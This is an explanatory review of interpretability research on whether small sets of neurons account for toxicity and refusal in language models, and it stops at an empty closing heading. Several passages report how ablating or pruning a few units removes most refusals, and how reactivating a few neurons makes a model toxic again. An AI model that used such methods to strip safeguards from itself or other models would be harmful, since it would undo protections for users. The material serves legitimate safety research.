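# How sparse and causally sufficient are the toxicity and safety neurons claimed in language models?

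## What does it mean to say that a few neurons carry toxicity or safety?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Models that learn from web text pick up insults and slurs, so developers train them further to avoid toxic text and decline harmful requests. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's computations from its internal parts, have looked for the components behind toxic text and refusals. Many report that a small set of neurons accounts for most of the toxic text or refusals. They call neurons that promote toxic text "toxic neurons" and neurons that support refusal and other safe behaviour "safety neurons".

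Claims that a few neurons carry toxicity or safety vary widely in the number of neurons involved. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, almost halved the toxicity of GPT-2's text by strengthening the output of 10 neurons. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, recovered about 90% of the effect of safety training by changing some 20,000 neurons, roughly 5% of the total in the models they studied. Both results count as evidence that a few neurons matter, but the two experiments also changed different things and measured different behaviour.

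### The residual stream and MLP neurons

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are usually described using the framework in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). For each token, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, which starts as a list of numbers representing that token. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it, so the residual stream at any depth is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

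Attention layers move information between token positions. MLP layers (for multi-layer perceptron, also called feed-forward layers) work on each position separately, and they contain the neurons at issue here. An MLP neuron is one unit in the hidden layer of such a block. It takes the dot product of the incoming vector x with a fixed key vector kᵢ and passes the result through a nonlinear function f. The outcome is a single number at each token, the neuron's activation mᵢ. The neuron then adds to the residual stream a second fixed vector, its value vector vᵢ, scaled by that activation. Leaving out constant terms, the whole block is a sum over its n neurons:

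MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ, where mᵢ = f(kᵢ · x)

Newer models such as Llama, Gemma and Mistral use gated MLPs. In these, each neuron's activation is the product of two numbers computed from x, only one of which passes through f, and the sum keeps the same form. GPT-2 medium, which appears in much of this research, has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons each, or 98,304 in all.

A neuron's value vector is the same for every input, and only its activation varies. A researcher can therefore look for the tokens a neuron promotes without running the model, by taking the dot product of its value vector with each token's vector. Tokens with a high product become more likely whenever the neuron has a positive activation. Geva and colleagues asked graduate students to look for patterns in the 30 highest-scoring tokens of randomly sampled value vectors. In GPT-2, about 37% of those tokens fitted a recognisable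 concept (one vector promoted "coffee", "tea" and "soda"), against 16% for random vectors. The method does better than chance but leaves most of the tokens unexplained. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used it on GPT-2 medium in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* and found value vectors whose top tokens were swear words and insults.

### Directions

A direction is a vector in activation space that researchers use to measure or change a property such as toxicity or refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed a refusal direction by subtracting the average residual stream over harmless requests from the average over harmful ones. Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that assigns one weight to each coordinate of the residual stream, to separate toxic from non-toxic comments.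 The probe reached 94% accuracy on comments it was not trained on, and its weights form the toxicity direction. With either kind of direction, researchers measure the property by taking the dot product of an activation with the direction, and change it by adding a multiple of the direction to the residual stream.

Directions in the residual stream need not line up with single neurons. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so the individual coordinates have no special meaning. A neuron whose value vector points along the toxicity direction can push the model strongly towards toxic text, but so can thousands of neurons that each contribute a little. Neurons and directions are therefore compatible descriptions up to a point, and the disagreement is over how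 many neurons it takes to produce the relevant shift.

### Safety training and its yardsticks

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further to imitate good answers to prompts. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses prompts with two answers, a preferred one y₊ and a rejected one y₋, and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with a frozen copy of the starting model. For each pair it minimises −log σ(β[log(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋))]), where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the frozen copy, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant that scales the comparison.

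Studies of toxicity usually give the model prompts that tend to draw out toxic continuations and have a separate classifier score the results from 0 to 1. Scores depend on the classifier, so raw scores from different papers are hard to compare. On the same 1,199 prompts, GPT-2 medium before any safety training averages 0.453 in Lee and colleagues, who used Google's Perspective API, and 0.545 in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), which used an open model called Detoxify. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes Perspective as the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement, but its last day of service is December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, nobody will be able to rerun the older experiments with the original scorer.

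Refusal is easier to count, but the count can also go wrong more easily. The common method is to report the share of answers that contain stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Arditi and colleagues note that this does not show whether the rest of the answer is coherent or harmful, so they add a second classifier that detects harmful content. Some studies compare the logits of refusing and agreeing tokens instead of examining the written answer, which is quicker but gives less information about what the model would go on to write.

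The third yardstick is a cost score. Chen and colleagues use a model trained to score each answer, with lower scores for safer answers, and treat zero as the dividing line between harmful and harmless. On one set of test prompts, Llama-2-7B scores 2.2 before any fine-tuning and −11.8 after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Because the score has no fixed top or bottom, a drop of five points means little unless it is compared with the change produced by the full training.

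All of these numbers can also improve when an intervention breaks the model, because incoherent text contains few insults. Careful studies therefore also report perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, to show that the intervention has preserved its general ability.

### Ablation, patching and the share of effect

Ablation replaces a component's activation with a value that carries no information about the current input, such as zero or the component's average over many texts. If the behaviour weakens, the component was contributing to it.

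Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with an activation from another run. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the standard version, which takes three runs. The researcher first runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in". In the third run, the researcher uses the Colosseum prompt again but overwrites one component's activation with the saved one. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark.

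Studies of safety neurons often patch between two models instead of two prompts, copying activations from the safety-trained model into the model as it was before that training. For each token, Chen and colleagues run the safety-trained model on the text so far, copy the chosen neurons' activations into the earlier model, and let that model produce the next token. Yang and colleagues instead set each neuron to its average activation after DPO. This fixed value can reproduce a general shift in a neuron's activity but not its response to a particular sentence.

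To compare results across models and scorers, it helps to express each one as a share of effect, the change from intervening on a set divided by the change from the whole of safety training:

share of effect = (patched − original) / (safety-trained − original)

The formula adapts the normalisation that Zhang and Nanda apply to patching between prompts. For GPT-2 medium, Yang and colleagues report a toxicity score of 0.545 for the original model, 0.465 after patching the 256 neurons whose value vectors align best with the toxicity direction, and 0.210 after DPO. Patching these neurons therefore reproduces (0.465 − 0.545) / (0.210 − 0.545), or 23.9%, of DPO's reduction in toxicity.

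A share of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a share of 1 means it had as much effect as training. Shares can exceed 1 because training also moves some neurons the wrong way, and a patch can leave those out. The shares of separate sets don't have to add up to 1. If two sets work only in combination, each has a share of 0 alone, but the pair may have a share of 1.

### Sufficient, necessary, specific and unique sets

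A set of neurons is *sufficient* when changing that set alone produces the behaviour. To test this, researchers patch the set's activations from a model that behaves safely into one that does not, and check whether the second model then behaves safely. Patching enough neurons will always produce safe behaviour, so the result is interesting only when the set is small. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) cautions that researchers who find a sufficient set have usually not shown it to be the smallest one.

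They also give a toy example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention component carries the word "Nobel" forward, and a neuron in the next layer combines it with "Peace" and promotes "Prize". Patching only the neuron's activation into a scrambled prompt restores "Prize", even though the attention component performed the first step, because the copied activation already includes that component's contribution. An activation taken from a safety-trained model likewise reflects whatever training changed in the layers before it.

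(Some work on circuits, including Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, uses "sufficient" more strictly, for components that reproduce the behaviour by themselves. A handful of neurons could hardly write a refusal unaided, and the looser sense is the relevant one here.)

A set of components is *necessary* if the behaviour fails without it, and the test is to ablate the set in a model that has the behaviour. A sufficient set need not be necessary. If either of two components can do a job, each is sufficient and neither is necessary, and real models contain backup components that become active when the usual ones fail. A necessary set may also be insufficient, like the attention component in the Nobel example, which restores nothing when patched alone.

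Removing any large group of neurons does some damage, so a set counts as *specific* only if removing it harms the target behaviour much more than it harms other behaviours, and much more than removing a matched random control does (a random set with the same number of units in each layer). Testing this requires ablating the chosen set and the control separately, and scoring each ablation on the target behaviour and on unrelated tasks. Li and Subramani use a similar control in their measure of necessity, which is the accuracy lost by removing the chosen set minus the accuracy lost by removing a random set of equal size.

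A set is *unique* if no substantially different set would pass the same tests. To check this, researchers can search again with another selection method, or with the first set excluded, and compare the results. Repeating the same method with a new random seed is a weaker check, because the method can keep selecting similar neurons even when a different set would also pass. Li and Subramani ran two selection methods on the same tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions, and the resulting sets shared on average only 16% of their combined neurons.

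*Perturbation Probing* (2026) describes 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B as causally necessary and sufficient for the gap between refusing and agreeing logits. Ablating them shrank the gap by 64%, while ablating 50 random neurons from the same layers changed it by 0.2%. Restoring them on scrambled prompts recovered 107.7% of the original gap. That is good evidence of sufficiency for this measure, and the random control is some evidence that the effect is specific to these neurons. "Necessary" is generous, because 36% of the gap remained after they were ablated. The results also don't show whether another set of 50 neurons would have done as well.

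### Detecting a behaviour and controlling it

Some studies select neurons by how well their activations predict a label. *SGM* (2025), a method for reducing toxicity in models that handle images and text, scores every neuron by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic example activates it more strongly than a randomly chosen harmless one. It leaves neurons at 0.5, which is chance, unchanged and damps the activations of those above a threshold in proportion to their score. A high AUROC shows that a neuron's activation correlates with toxicity, but only the damping can test the stronger claim that the model's output depends on that neuron.

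A neuron can detect a behaviour without controlling it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B-it about real and invented places. A single MLP neuron distinguished the two with 88% accuracy, but ablating the 500 most discriminating neurons in that layer did not change the model's behaviour, and it kept making up answers. This experiment studied fabrication rather than toxicity, and redundancy may explain part of the null result because other layers held the same information. For output format, however, they found one direction that both detected and controlled the behaviour.

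Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, found something similar for directions across four models and 50 concepts. They measured how strongly a model's output responds when its activations are moved along a direction. Directions from linear probes produced a response only 37.6% greater than random directions did. Restricting the probes to the part of activation space that the output is sensitive to improved steering by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and reduced detection accuracy by only 3%. It seems that many directions detect a concept about equally well, but only some of them change the output when activations are moved along them.

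How small are the reported sets of neurons when each is measured as a share of the same total, and how much of the effect of safety training do they reproduce? Would the results hold with a different replacement value, or on data that wasn't used to choose the neurons? Are the sufficient sets also necessary, specific or unique? If a direction spread over many neurons explains the same experiments, what does singling out a few of them add?

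## How small are the claimed sets when they are counted in the same way?

Published estimates run from about 5% of a model's neurons down to about 0.01%, and researchers often compare these percentages directly, even when the studies counted different units. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts its own 0.1% of parameters with 3% in one earlier study and 5% in another. Zhao and colleagues counted whole rows and columns of matrices. The 3% comes from *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which counted single weights, the individual numbers in a model's matrices. The 5% comes from Chen and colleagues, who counted MLP neurons. The lowest figure in the table below is from *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*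 (2026), which covers ten models that handle both images and text.

| Study | Behaviour | Unit counted | Size | Basis of selection | Test passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues' toxic neurons, as patched by Yang and colleagues | Toxic text in GPT-2 medium | MLP neuron | 256 of 98,304 (0.26%) | Value vectors closest to the toxicity direction | Patching gives 23.9% of DPO's effect |
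| Chen and colleagues | Harmful answers in three 7B models | MLP neuron | 20,000 (2.9% to 5.7%) | Largest change in activation after DPO | Patching recovers over 90% of DPO's safety score; matched random sets have no effect |
| Zhao and colleagues | Refusal in three chat models | Row or column of an attention or MLP matrix | Under 1%; 2,329 units in Llama-3-8B | Large effect on a layer's output for every harmful query | Ablation removes most refusals; random sets of equal size do not |
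| Wei and colleagues | Refusal in Llama-2-chat | Single weight | Under 3% | Important for refusals but not for ordinary answers | Removal ends most refusals and preserves much of the model's general accuracy |
| *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* | Refusal in ten models | Neuron, mostly in MLP gates | 48 to 130 (about 0.01%) | Repeated rounds of detection | Ablation lowers refusals by 9% to 33% |

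Two other papers from 2026 also give figures far below 5%. In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) attribute much of refusal to 0.1% of MLP activations, a share they fixed in advance. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) cite in their related work a claim that a single MLP neuron is sufficient.

### Fixed counts and changing denominators

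Chen and colleagues' "5%" is a fixed count of about 20,000 neurons. They ranked neurons by how much their activations changed after DPO and patched increasing numbers of them from the top. Recovery passed 90% at about 20,000, the number they used for all three models. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers of 11,008 MLP neurons, or 352,256, so 20,000 is 5.7% of them. It is 4.4% of Mistral-7B's 458,752 and 2.9% of Gemma-7B's 688,128. The percentage is lower for Gemma only because it has more neurons, so it doesn't show that safety is sparser there.

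There is also no natural boundary at 20,000 neurons. The safety score improved gradually as more neurons were patched, so a threshold of 80% would have produced a smaller set and one of 95% a larger set. The activation changes don't single out 20,000 neurons either. In Llama-2-7B, only 876 neurons had a change score above 0.1, while the 20,000th neuron scored about 0.035.

Researchers also chose most of the other set sizes in advance. Wei and colleagues compared selection methods under a cap of 3%, and *Tripwire* (2026) uses a budget of 2,500 neurons per model. A preset size is fine for comparing methods, but it doesn't show how many neurons a behaviour needs.

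The units also differ greatly in how many weights they contain. One MLP neuron in Llama-2-7B has 12,288 weights, made up of two vectors of 4,096 that read from the residual stream and a value vector of the same length. A single row or column of an MLP weight matrix has a third as many. An attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer, has about 2.1 million. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads, so a single head is 0.1% of the total when heads are counted, but 0.03% when weights are counted.

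Wei and colleagues also report a figure with a different denominator, 2.5% of "ranks". Any matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, each of which usually contributes to every entry, so removing 2.5% of the ranks can change all of the weights. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) select whole rows but report a share of weights. They attribute the refusals that training added to Llama-3.1-8B to 1% of the weights.

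Counting weights allows a rough comparison. The attention and MLP matrices of Llama-2-7B contain about 6.5 billion weights, and the 20,000 neurons of Chen and colleagues account for 246 million of them, or 3.8%, close to the 3% of Wei and colleagues. The 2,329 units that Zhao and colleagues found in Llama-3-8B make up about 0.14% of the weights in that model's layers, and the 256 toxic neurons make up about 0.17% of those in GPT-2 medium. So most of the apparent gap between Chen's and Wei's results comes from the choice of unit, but Zhao's set is still more than 20 times smaller than either as a share of weights.

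Part of that remaining gap probably comes from differences between the experiments. Chen and colleagues measured how many neurons they had to change to make an earlier model safe, whereas Zhao and colleagues measured how many units they could remove before refusals failed. Breaking a mechanism can take far fewer changes than rebuilding it, because losing one step may be enough to stop it.

Equal shares of weights can also affect very different numbers of neurons. Wei and colleagues took the same top share of weights from every row of every matrix, then discarded those that also mattered for ordinary answers. Their 3% of weights can therefore affect nearly every neuron in the model, while Chen and colleagues patched 20,000 neurons, about 6% of the MLP neurons in Llama-2-7B.

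When Wei and colleagues skipped the discarding step and removed the weights that scored highest for refusals, average accuracy on six general tasks fell from 0.58 to about 0.35, roughly what guessing would give. Accuracy stayed above 0.5 when they included the step. Many of the weights that matter most for refusal seem to matter for general tasks too, and the 3% seems to be what remains after discarding those.

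A set's size also means little without the size of its effect. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* ablates only 48 to 130 neurons, but at least two thirds of refusals remain. In some models, the ablation mainly removed stock refusal phrases. On prompts from outside the data used to select the neurons, the drop in refusals measured by a judge model was as little as 0.09 times the drop measured by keyword matching.

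### The safety-specific neurons of Zhao and colleagues

For a harmful query x, Zhao and colleagues define the importance of a unit N (one row or column) in layer i as

‖hᵢ(x; N off) − hᵢ(x)‖₂

where hᵢ(x) is the layer's output and "N off" means that the unit's weights are zero. The score is thus the length of the change in the output. A unit counts as a safety neuron if its score reaches a threshold ε for every query in a collection of harmful queries. The method needs no labelled answers, and the threshold, rather than a preset share, determines the size of the set.

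Because a unit must pass on every query, the set shrinks as the collection grows. In Llama-3-8B it fell from 8,912 units with 10 documents to 3,594 with 100 and 2,329 with 200, then barely changed, reaching 2,314 with 800. This is good evidence that the selection doesn't depend on a few unusual queries. But with a different ε, the set would level off at a different size.

Zhao and colleagues variously describe the set as under 1%, about 0.5% and 0.1%, but don't give the total number of units. Llama-3-8B has about 1.7 million units if we count one row or column per hidden unit in each of the seven matrices in a layer. The set's 2,329 units are 0.14% of that total, or 0.5% of the model's 458,752 MLP neurons. The 0.1% and 0.5% figures could therefore describe the same set.

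Since the detection step uses only harmful queries, it could also select units that matter for all text. The controls have to rule this out. Zhao and colleagues ablated the set in three models, then ablated an equal number of randomly selected units:

| Model | Harmful answers: original / random set off / safety set off | General accuracy: original / random set off / safety set off |
|---|---|---|
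| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4.2% / 6.0% / 87.2% | 36.5% / 35.6% / 34.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 19.0% / 21.9% / 82.8% | 70.6% / 68.4% / 67.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 36.7% / 38.6% / 86.5% | 51.4% / 51.5% / 50.3% |

The contrast is large and holds across all three models, which makes this one of the stronger results in the table of claims. However, Zhao and colleagues identified harmful answers by keyword matching, which has the weaknesses already described. They also don't mention matching the random units to the safety units by layer or type of matrix. In Llama-2-7B, 77% of the safety units were in attention layers, whereas a uniform random draw would put only about a third there. The control therefore doesn't show whether these particular units matter or whether any similar group of attention units would have the same effect.

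The label "safety-specific" may also be too strong. When Zhao and colleagues ran the same detection method on Wikipedia text, they found "foundation neurons" that overlapped with the safety set. They tried to make safety more robust by training only the safety units outside the overlap, but there were too few of these to protect the model fully during later fine-tuning. *Who Transfers Safety?* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used a similar importance score and found an overlap of more than 90% between the top units for harmful prompts and those for ordinary ones. Such a large overlap is hard to reconcile with the small accuracy losses above, unless the two accuracy tests (general knowledge and school mathematics) miss much of what the shared units do.

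Zhao and colleagues also trained only the safety units, using 50 documents in which a model refuses harmful questions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average rate of harmful answers under several kinds of attack fell from 65.5% to 2.0%. But this is weak evidence that safety is located in those units. When Zhang and colleagues trained a random set of units in Llama-3.1-8B, the rate of harmful answers on one benchmark fell from 30.2% to 5.2%. Training an equal number of selected units lowered the rate to 0.2%, so selection helped, but training the random set achieved 83% of that reduction.

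### Results by language

Zhao and colleagues repeated the detection in English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese. For each pair of languages, they measured the share of one language's safety units that also appeared in the other's set. This share was usually below 30%, and they concluded that each language has its own safety neurons and that safety does not transfer between languages.

The overlap does not fully support that conclusion. Two random sets that each contained 0.5% of the units would share only about 0.5% of their members, so even a 10% overlap would be 20 times the overlap expected by chance. A threshold can also exaggerate the differences, because a unit that just passes it in English and just misses it in Thai counts as unshared.

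In Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and colleagues ablated the safety units that each of several other languages, including Thai and Bengali, shares with English. Harmful answers in those languages rose by 5.7 to 11.9 percentage points, compared with at most 1.4 points for random units. The languages therefore share some of their safety mechanism with English. But ablating each language's full safety set raised harmful answers by 26 to 37 points on average across all the languages tested, so the shared units seem to account for a minority of the effect. Zhang and colleagues' claim that other languages rely strictly on the units they share with English is also too strong.

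### Attention or MLP?

Zhao and colleagues place most safety units in attention layers, while Chen and colleagues place them in MLP layers. Much of this disagreement comes from where each group looked. Chen and colleagues examined only MLP neurons, in models whose safety training had changed only the MLP layers, so they could not have found anything in attention. Zhang and colleagues searched only attention matrices, reasoning that attention routes information while MLP layers retrieve facts. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) notes the conflicting findings, then assumes that MLP layers contain safety neurons and searches there.

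Zhao and colleagues did examine both MLP and attention units, but they scored them in different quantities. They scored an MLP unit by the size of its contribution to the layer's output. For a unit in the query or key matrices, which determine how much each token draws on the others, they used the change in those attention proportions. They argue that the two kinds of change go together, but a change of 0.1 in attention proportions is not equivalent to a change of 0.1 in the layer's output, and they describe only one threshold for both. The 77% in attention could change considerably if all the units were scored on the same scale.

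Wei and colleagues also covered both attention and MLP layers, and found less overlap in MLP layers between the weights important for safety and those important for ordinary answers. This suggests that safety is easier to separate from general ability in MLP layers. Their method could not show where most of the important weights are, because it began with the same share of weights from every row. Eswar and colleagues ranked attention and MLP rows together and found most of the top ones in MLP layers, but MLP layers also contain most of the rows.

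The safety mechanism may not have a single location. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) argues that attention heads and MLP neurons do different jobs, and measures both against the same refusal direction. It argues that attention must detect the harmful part of a request, because MLP neurons can't compare tokens, and that the neurons then transform and stabilise the resulting signal. This is plausible when the harm depends on a combination of words, but less so for a slur or the name of a weapon, because a neuron can respond to a harmful word at that word's own position.

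A division of labour, with detection in early attention layers and processing in later MLP layers, would also help explain why studies disagree about depth. Zhao and colleagues found that refusals in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B depended heavily on units in the first 10 of 32 layers. At least in Llama-2, most of these units were in attention. Chen and colleagues found that the MLP neurons that changed most were in the deep layers of the same two model families, and *Tripwire* reports a peak in layers 12 to 16 of its Llama models. Gemma-7B fits less well, because Chen and colleagues found its safety neurons mainly in the initial and final layers, with the highest-ranked ones in the shallower layers.

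## Do toxic neurons explain why preference training makes a model less toxic?

In the models tested, toxic neurons explain less than a quarter of the drop in toxicity that DPO produces. The idea that they explain most of it comes from Lee and colleagues, who concluded that DPO leaves GPT-2's toxic neurons in place but reduces their activation. Yang and colleagues then measured how much of the drop this accounts for, and proposed that DPO works mainly through small shifts in about half of all MLP neurons. Their evidence against the original claim is strong, but their evidence for this alternative is weaker because they selected the neurons using the change they wanted to explain.

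### The original claim

Lee and colleagues trained their toxicity probe on the last layer's residual stream, averaged over the tokens of each comment. They compared the probe with every value vector in GPT-2 medium by cosine similarity (the dot product of two vectors after scaling each to length 1) and kept the 128 closest. One neuron in layer 19 promoted swear words along with "garbage" and "trash", while one in layer 12 promoted "delusional", "arrogant" and "nonsense". The cutoff of 128 doesn't match any boundary in the data, and Yang and colleagues later found that toxic tokens stop appearing after roughly the 60 closest vectors.

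To test whether these vectors matter, Lee and colleagues subtracted one at a time from the last layer's residual stream as the model wrote. Subtracting the value vector of the layer-19 neuron lowered average toxicity from 0.453 to 0.305. DPO lowered it to 0.208, so subtracting this one vector reproduced 60% of DPO's effect. But the subtraction pushed the residual stream away from swear words at every token, whether or not the neuron was active, and left the neuron itself unchanged. *Beyond Toxic Neurons* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), the first version of Yang's paper, reports that setting the activations of all 128 neurons to zero lowered toxicity only to 0.409, or 18% of DPO's effect.

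Lee and colleagues made 24,576 pairs of continuations to Wikipedia sentences for the DPO training. The preferred continuation was GPT-2's usual one. To produce the rejected one, an algorithm called PPLM used the probe to push GPT-2's activations towards toxicity. Training barely changed the weights, and every parameter, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version. Yet the toxic neurons were less active than before on the 1,199 test prompts.

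To find out why, Lee and colleagues compared the residual stream just before a toxic neuron's layer in the two models. The difference,

δ = x(after DPO) − x(before DPO),

was similar from prompt to prompt. It moved the residual stream away from the toxic neurons' key vectors, so those neurons activated less. The difference came from tiny changes to many value vectors in earlier layers. Oddly, most of those changes pointed in the opposite direction to δ. This works because most GPT-2 neurons have a slightly negative activation on any given input, and multiplying a changed value vector by a negative number reverses the change.

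According to this explanation, preference training slightly changes thousands of weights, and these changes keep a few toxic neurons inactive. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) similarly describes the finding as "distributed offsets" that bypass the regions where toxic neurons become active. Yang and colleagues mainly dispute the claim that keeping these neurons inactive is what makes the text less toxic.

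The published version of Lee's study added Llama-2-7B, where the mechanism looked different from the one in the first model. A gated neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, and both fell in the toxic neurons. Earlier layers showed no comparable shift.

Lee and colleagues also tried to reverse the effect of DPO. When they made seven toxic neurons in GPT-2 more sensitive to their input, toxicity returned to 0.458, about its level before DPO. In Llama-2, reactivating as few as eight neurons raised toxicity from 0.138 to between 0.217 and 0.244, which is 36% to 48% of the way back to the original 0.359. The GPT-2 result shows that a few very active neurons can make a model toxic again, but not that quieting them was what made it less toxic, since amplifying a neuron can push its activation well past its old level.

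### How much the toxic neurons account for

Yang and colleagues tested the claim in GPT-2 medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. For each model, they trained a toxicity probe with accuracy above 91% and ran DPO on pairs made by Lee's method. They then ran each model on the same 1,199 prompts and measured every neuron's average activation over 20 generated tokens. Finally, they set chosen neurons in the original model to their average activations after DPO. Andrew Lee, who led the original study, co-authored the later version of this paper, and his involvement is the closest thing to a reply.

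They defined toxic neurons in two ways. The broader set contains the 256 neurons whose value vectors are closest to the probe. The narrower set keeps only those with at least one toxic token among their ten nearest, as judged by GPT-4o. GPT-2 has 59 of these, and patching them lowers toxicity from 0.545 to 0.479. DPO lowers it to 0.210, so the share of effect is

(0.545 − 0.479) / (0.545 − 0.210) = 0.066 / 0.335 = 19.7%.

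The table gives the toxicity score after each intervention, with the share of DPO's effect in brackets.

| Intervention | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Patch neurons with toxic tokens (59, 7, 3 and 14 neurons) | 0.479 (19.7%) | 0.491 (2.0%) | 0.487 (0.4%) | 0.505 (0.6%) |
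| Patch the 256 neurons closest to the probe | 0.465 (23.9%) | 0.488 (3.1%) | 0.482 (2.5%) | 0.455 (16.5%) |
| Patch all four neuron groups (about half of all neurons) | 0.139 (121%) | 0.278 (85%) | 0.260 (94%) | 0.138 (117%) |
| Subtract the probe in the last layer | 0.310 (70%) | 0.335 (63%) | 0.260 (94%) | 0.350 (50%) |

The range of 2.5% to 24% in Yang and colleagues' abstract is for the sets of 256 neurons. With the narrower definition, the range is 0.4% to 19.7%. The smallest figures are too small to interpret, because patching three neurons in Gemma changed the score by 0.001, one unit in the last reported digit. Mistral's score after DPO is 0.191 in one table and 0.221 in another. Using the second score would raise the share for its 256 neurons from 16.5% to 18.2%, which doesn't change the conclusion.

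The patch's use of averages is probably not the only reason the shares are low, at least in GPT-2. In the first version of the paper, which scored text with Perspective, patching the 128 toxic neurons to their averages gave 20% of DPO's effect, close to the 18% from zeroing them. Zeroing only the 36 with positive activations gave 22%. This is more than zeroing all 128 because a toxic neuron with a negative activation pushes the model away from toxic text, and zeroing it removes that push.

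The toxic neurons closest to the probe do seem to be special, but their effect is too small to explain DPO's. In Mistral, these 256 neurons are 0.06% of the total and reproduce 16.5% of DPO's effect, while a set of about 71,000 neurons that promote toxicity and became less active after DPO reproduces only 1.6%. In Llama, 256 neurons lower toxicity to 0.488, and so does a similar set of about 61,000.

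The experiment also tests only sufficiency, so DPO's effect might still depend on these neurons having low activations. A direct test would restore their pre-DPO activations in the trained model and measure how much toxicity returns. Lee's reversal experiment comes close, but it amplified the neurons instead of restoring those activations.

### Four groups of neurons

If toxic neurons account for so little, where does the rest come from? Yang and colleagues estimated each neuron's contribution by how much less it wrote along the probe after DPO. For neuron i, with activation mᵢ, value vector vᵢ and probe W, they computed

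Δᵢ = (mᵢvᵢ before DPO − mᵢvᵢ after DPO) · W / ‖W‖.

A positive Δᵢ means that the neuron pushes the residual stream less towards toxicity after DPO than before. Between 52% and 58% of neurons had a positive Δᵢ, depending on the model, and the rest pushed more towards toxicity than before. These opposing changes partly cancel, and the remainder is the net effect of DPO.

Yang and colleagues divided the neurons with a positive Δᵢ into four groups by whether each neuron's value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation before DPO was positive or negative.

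| Value vector | Activation before DPO | Change that reduces toxicity | Share of neurons with positive Δᵢ: GPT-2 / Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | Falls | 6.9% / 25.4% |
| Towards toxicity | Negative | Becomes more negative | 39.1% / 24.4% |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Rises | 3.2% / 24.6% |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Becomes less negative | 50.9% / 25.5% |

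The toxic neurons that DPO quietened in Lee's study belong to the group in the first row. In the last row, a neuron with a negative activation adds its value vector in reverse, so a vector that points away from toxicity promotes it. Yang and colleagues reversed some of these vectors and found swear words among the nearest tokens. DPO moves these activations towards zero, which weakens this effect. About 87% of neurons in GPT-2 and half in the three newer models have negative activations. In the newer models, these activations can also be large, because each is the product of two numbers, one of which can take either sign.

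Patching all four groups lowered toxicity to 0.139 in GPT-2, below the 0.210 that DPO achieved. In Llama, patching lowered it to 0.278, slightly above DPO's 0.241. Across the four models, patching achieved 85% to 121% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, far more than any set of toxic neurons did.

The share in GPT-2 exceeds 100% because the patch leaves out the neurons that DPO moved the wrong way. Those neurons need not have a share of −21%, because the shares of separate sets don't have to add up to 100%. In Gemma, patching the four groups gives 94% and patching every other MLP neuron gives −81%. Together the two sets include all the MLP neurons, yet their shares add up to about 12%. Neurons in one layer affect the input to later layers, and a classifier's score need not rise in proportion to the number of insults, so the effect of patching a set depends on what else has changed. So a share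 of 24% for the toxic neurons doesn't mean that other neurons are responsible for exactly 76%.

The patch also slightly worsened GPT-2's continuations of Wikipedia sentences. Yang and colleagues scored these by how many words they shared with the real continuations. The score fell from 0.193 to 0.170 with the patch, whereas DPO left it at 0.195. Perplexity hardly changed, which is surprising for a model with over half its neurons held at fixed values. This may be because the patch was applied only at the last token position, as the first version of the paper describes.

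### Does the evidence support the distributed account?

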